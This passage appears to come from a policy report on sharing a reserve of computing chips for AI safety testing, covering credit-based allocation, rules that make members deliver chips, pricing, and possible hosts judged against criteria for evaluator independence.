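Max-min fairness does not account for past use, so a developer that often lends capacity gets no priority when it needs to borrow. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one user receives twice as much as another over five periods, although both have the same average demand.

In Karma, a member earns a credit for each unit that others borrow from it and spends a credit for each unit it borrows. Members with the most credits borrow first. Suppose A, B and C each start with 100 credits and keep first claim on their own 100 chips. In the first week, A lends 20 chips to B and 40 to C. A then has 160 credits, B has 80 and C has 60.

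In the second week, A and C each need 200 chips, while B needs 40 and lends its other 60. Max-min fairness would give A and C 130 each. Karma gives all 60 spare chips to A, so A gets 160 and C gets its own 100.

| Chips over both weeks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | 170 | 160 | 270 |
| Karma | 200 | 160 | 240 |

Karma can also guarantee members only part of their share. This makes the common pool larger, but a member short of credits could get less than its full share in a given week.

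Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that under Karma, a member cannot increase its total allocation by overstating its needs. A member that knows everyone's future demand perfectly can gain slightly by understating its needs, but if it guesses wrong it can lose much of its allocation. This is another reason to keep release dates confidential, since they would help members predict demand. In tests on real demand records, Karma used capacity as fully as max-min fairness and reduced differences in performance between users by a factor of up to 2.4.

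The proof assumes that members lie only to get more for themselves, but rival developers may also lie just to hurt each other. In the first week, B could claim 200 chips under max-min fairness, receive 130, leave 10 idle and cut C's allocation from 140 to 130. Under Karma, B would lose 10 credits by doing this, a small loss if it delayed a rival's launch.

Karma also treats unmet demand as gone by the next period, but an unfinished safety test still has to run. When a common shock makes every member need its full share, nobody has chips to lend, so members can't use credits to get more.

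### Making members deliver

Allocation rules can divide only the chips that members supply. In the earlier on-off example, replacing 500 H100 chips with a pool of 300 saves about $4.4 million a year, or $880,000 per member. The pool saves money overall only if the rules that protect it cost less than that.

| Supply rule | Illustrative terms | Yearly cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Each pays $1.3 million on 1 January, with interest at 8% | $50,000 |
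| Third party holds the chips | 20% added to the price | $260,000 |
| Penalty for failing to deliver | $200,000 per failure, with one honest breakdown every five years | $40,000 |
| Test calls | 60 chips for one day a month | $43,000 |

If members pay in advance, they can see before the year begins whether the pool can afford its chips. However, a member may still not release the chips that sit in its own data centre.

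To deter a member from refusing, the penalty multiplied by the chance of proving the refusal must exceed what the member gains. If a member gains $100,000 by refusing and the operator can prove only half of such refusals, the penalty must exceed $200,000. Honest members will sometimes have to pay it too, when equipment breaks down, although the money can go to the members left short. But if delaying a rival were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, as in the earlier invented example, no penalty that members would plausibly accept could deter a refusal.

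In a test call, the operator asks a member for chips without warning to see whether they arrive. A member that fails a quarter of these requests has a 68% chance of failing at least one of four calls, and a 97% chance of failing at least one of twelve. The calls have to look like real requests, because a member could otherwise pass every test and refuse only when a competitor's launch depended on the chips.

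Giving the chips to a third party is the most expensive of these rules, but it prevents members from withholding them. In this example, the third party could charge up to 67% above cost before separate reserves became cheaper.

### What to charge for a busy week

Research on shared batteries gives some guidance on prices. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the company that owns the battery can charge the most profitable price or the lowest price that covers its costs. In their simulation, sharing cut users' total costs by 34.7% compared with owning separate batteries. The company also buys extra electricity for rare peaks instead of building a battery large enough for all of them. A testing pool could rent cloud chips in the same way, although a common shock might leave everyone trying to rent the same chips.

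The electricity bills in that model include a charge for each user's highest demand. Such a charge would be a poor way to divide a testing pool's costs, because a developer would pay the same for a large campaign in an empty week as in a crowded one.

Tucker and Alizadeh (2021), in *An Online Scheduling Algorithm for a Community Energy Storage System*, raise the price of using a shared battery as it fills up. Each user submits several acceptable schedules and says what each is worth. The manager immediately accepts one or refuses the request, and never promises more than the battery can hold. The method guarantees users at least a fixed fraction of the value they would have received if the manager had known every request in advance.

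Suppose a testing pool charges $2 per chip-hour in a quiet week and $8 in a crowded one. A campaign that needs 100 chips for a week would cost about $34,000 in the quiet week or $134,000 in the crowded one. A developer would wait if the delay cost it less than the $100,000 difference, so the pool could tell which campaigns were urgent by seeing who paid the higher price. But a rich developer could outbid a small evaluator whose test mattered more to the public. A pool could prevent this by setting aside some capacity for evaluators at a fixed price.

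### Keeping a guaranteed base

The partial pooling described earlier also limits the damage from withholding. In the on-off example, if each of the five developers keeps a base of *b* units, the pool has to cover the other 100 − *b* for up to three developers at once. The total is:

5b + 3(100 − b) = 300 + 2b

The fifth column below shows the total shortage when three developers are testing and one of the two idle members refuses to lend its fifth of the pool. The last column shows how much of their needs the members could meet if a common shock made all five test at once and every member delivered its share.

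| Base per developer | Pool | Total capacity | Saving | Shortage after one refusal | Needs met in a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 300 | 300 | 40% | 60 units | 60% |
| 20 units | 240 | 340 | 32% | 48 units | 68% |
| 40 units | 180 | 380 | 24% | 36 units | 76% |
| 60 units | 120 | 420 | 16% | 24 units | 84% |
| 80 units | 60 | 460 | 8% | 12 units | 92% |
| 100 units | 0 | 500 | None | None | 100% |

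A base of 40 units gives up 40% of the saving and removes 40% of the shortage. If one member never lends, the pool still runs short in 2.7% of weeks at any base below 100 units, but each shortage is smaller.

Under Karma's guarantee, members lend whatever part of their guaranteed share they are not using, so each developer could have first claim on 30 chips in a pool of 300 without any extra chips being needed. That protects a developer from other members' claims, but not from members that fail to hand over chips. If a third party held the chips, a first claim could therefore replace much of the private base.

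Developers would still need some private capacity to run their secret models. In the earlier example where that capacity makes up 60 of a campaign's 100 units, sharing cannot save more than 16% unless models can run at other sites.

### Who could run it

An industry body, a government institute or a non-profit fund could host the reserve. None of the three has announced a plan to hold chips that developers could share for their own tests.

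| Possible host | Status in early December 2026 | Plans for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned, with no reported launch | None reported |
| US government testing centre | In operation | An outside proposal for 128 to 512 chips for government tests |
| AI Assessment Fund | Proposed in 2025 | Would share money, not chips |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Standards Authority without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still unclear.

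The idea began with a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which was closer to a shared reserve. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding, including "the necessary compute resources for large-scale testing", for a body that would test models before release, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, so open membership would be especially important for a reserve run by such a body.

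The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes giving the government centre its own highly secure cluster, with national laboratories providing extra computing for less sensitive tests. The suggested 128 to 512 chips could run one to four of the earlier base-case campaigns at a time. Renting 512 H100s would cost about $11 million a year, a small part of the proposed annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, so security and specialist staff would probably cost more than chips. According to the memo, the centre could not safely host models' weights without a secure enough cluster.

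Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose the fund in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, which Koivula and Tlaie say would also ease antitrust concerns. A $10 million contribution could rent about 450 H100s for a year, so the fund could afford a modest reserve if its rules allowed one.

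AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers criteria for comparing these hosts. It calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. It also says evaluators should have protection from retaliation, secure funding, freedom to publish and the same access as highly privileged employees, and that companies should use several evaluation organisations.

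The Standards Authority would fail the first condition if its founders governed it and it tested their models itself. It could still set standards and leave the testing to independent groups. But if it controlled the chips, it could punish a critical evaluator by moving that evaluator's tests to the back of the queue. A published allocation rule and a fixed share of the chips for evaluators would make that harder.

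A government centre avoids ownership by developers, but the letter's conditions cover pressure from companies, not politicians. Concern about White House influence over the US centre shows that a public host would also need protection from political pressure.

The proposed fund best meets the conditions on ownership and payment, because developers would not choose or directly pay their assessors. Developers could still threaten to stop contributing after an unwelcome finding, so the fund would need several years of funding in advance. It would also have to negotiate access to each model separately, because paying for chips does not give an evaluator the right to test any model on them.
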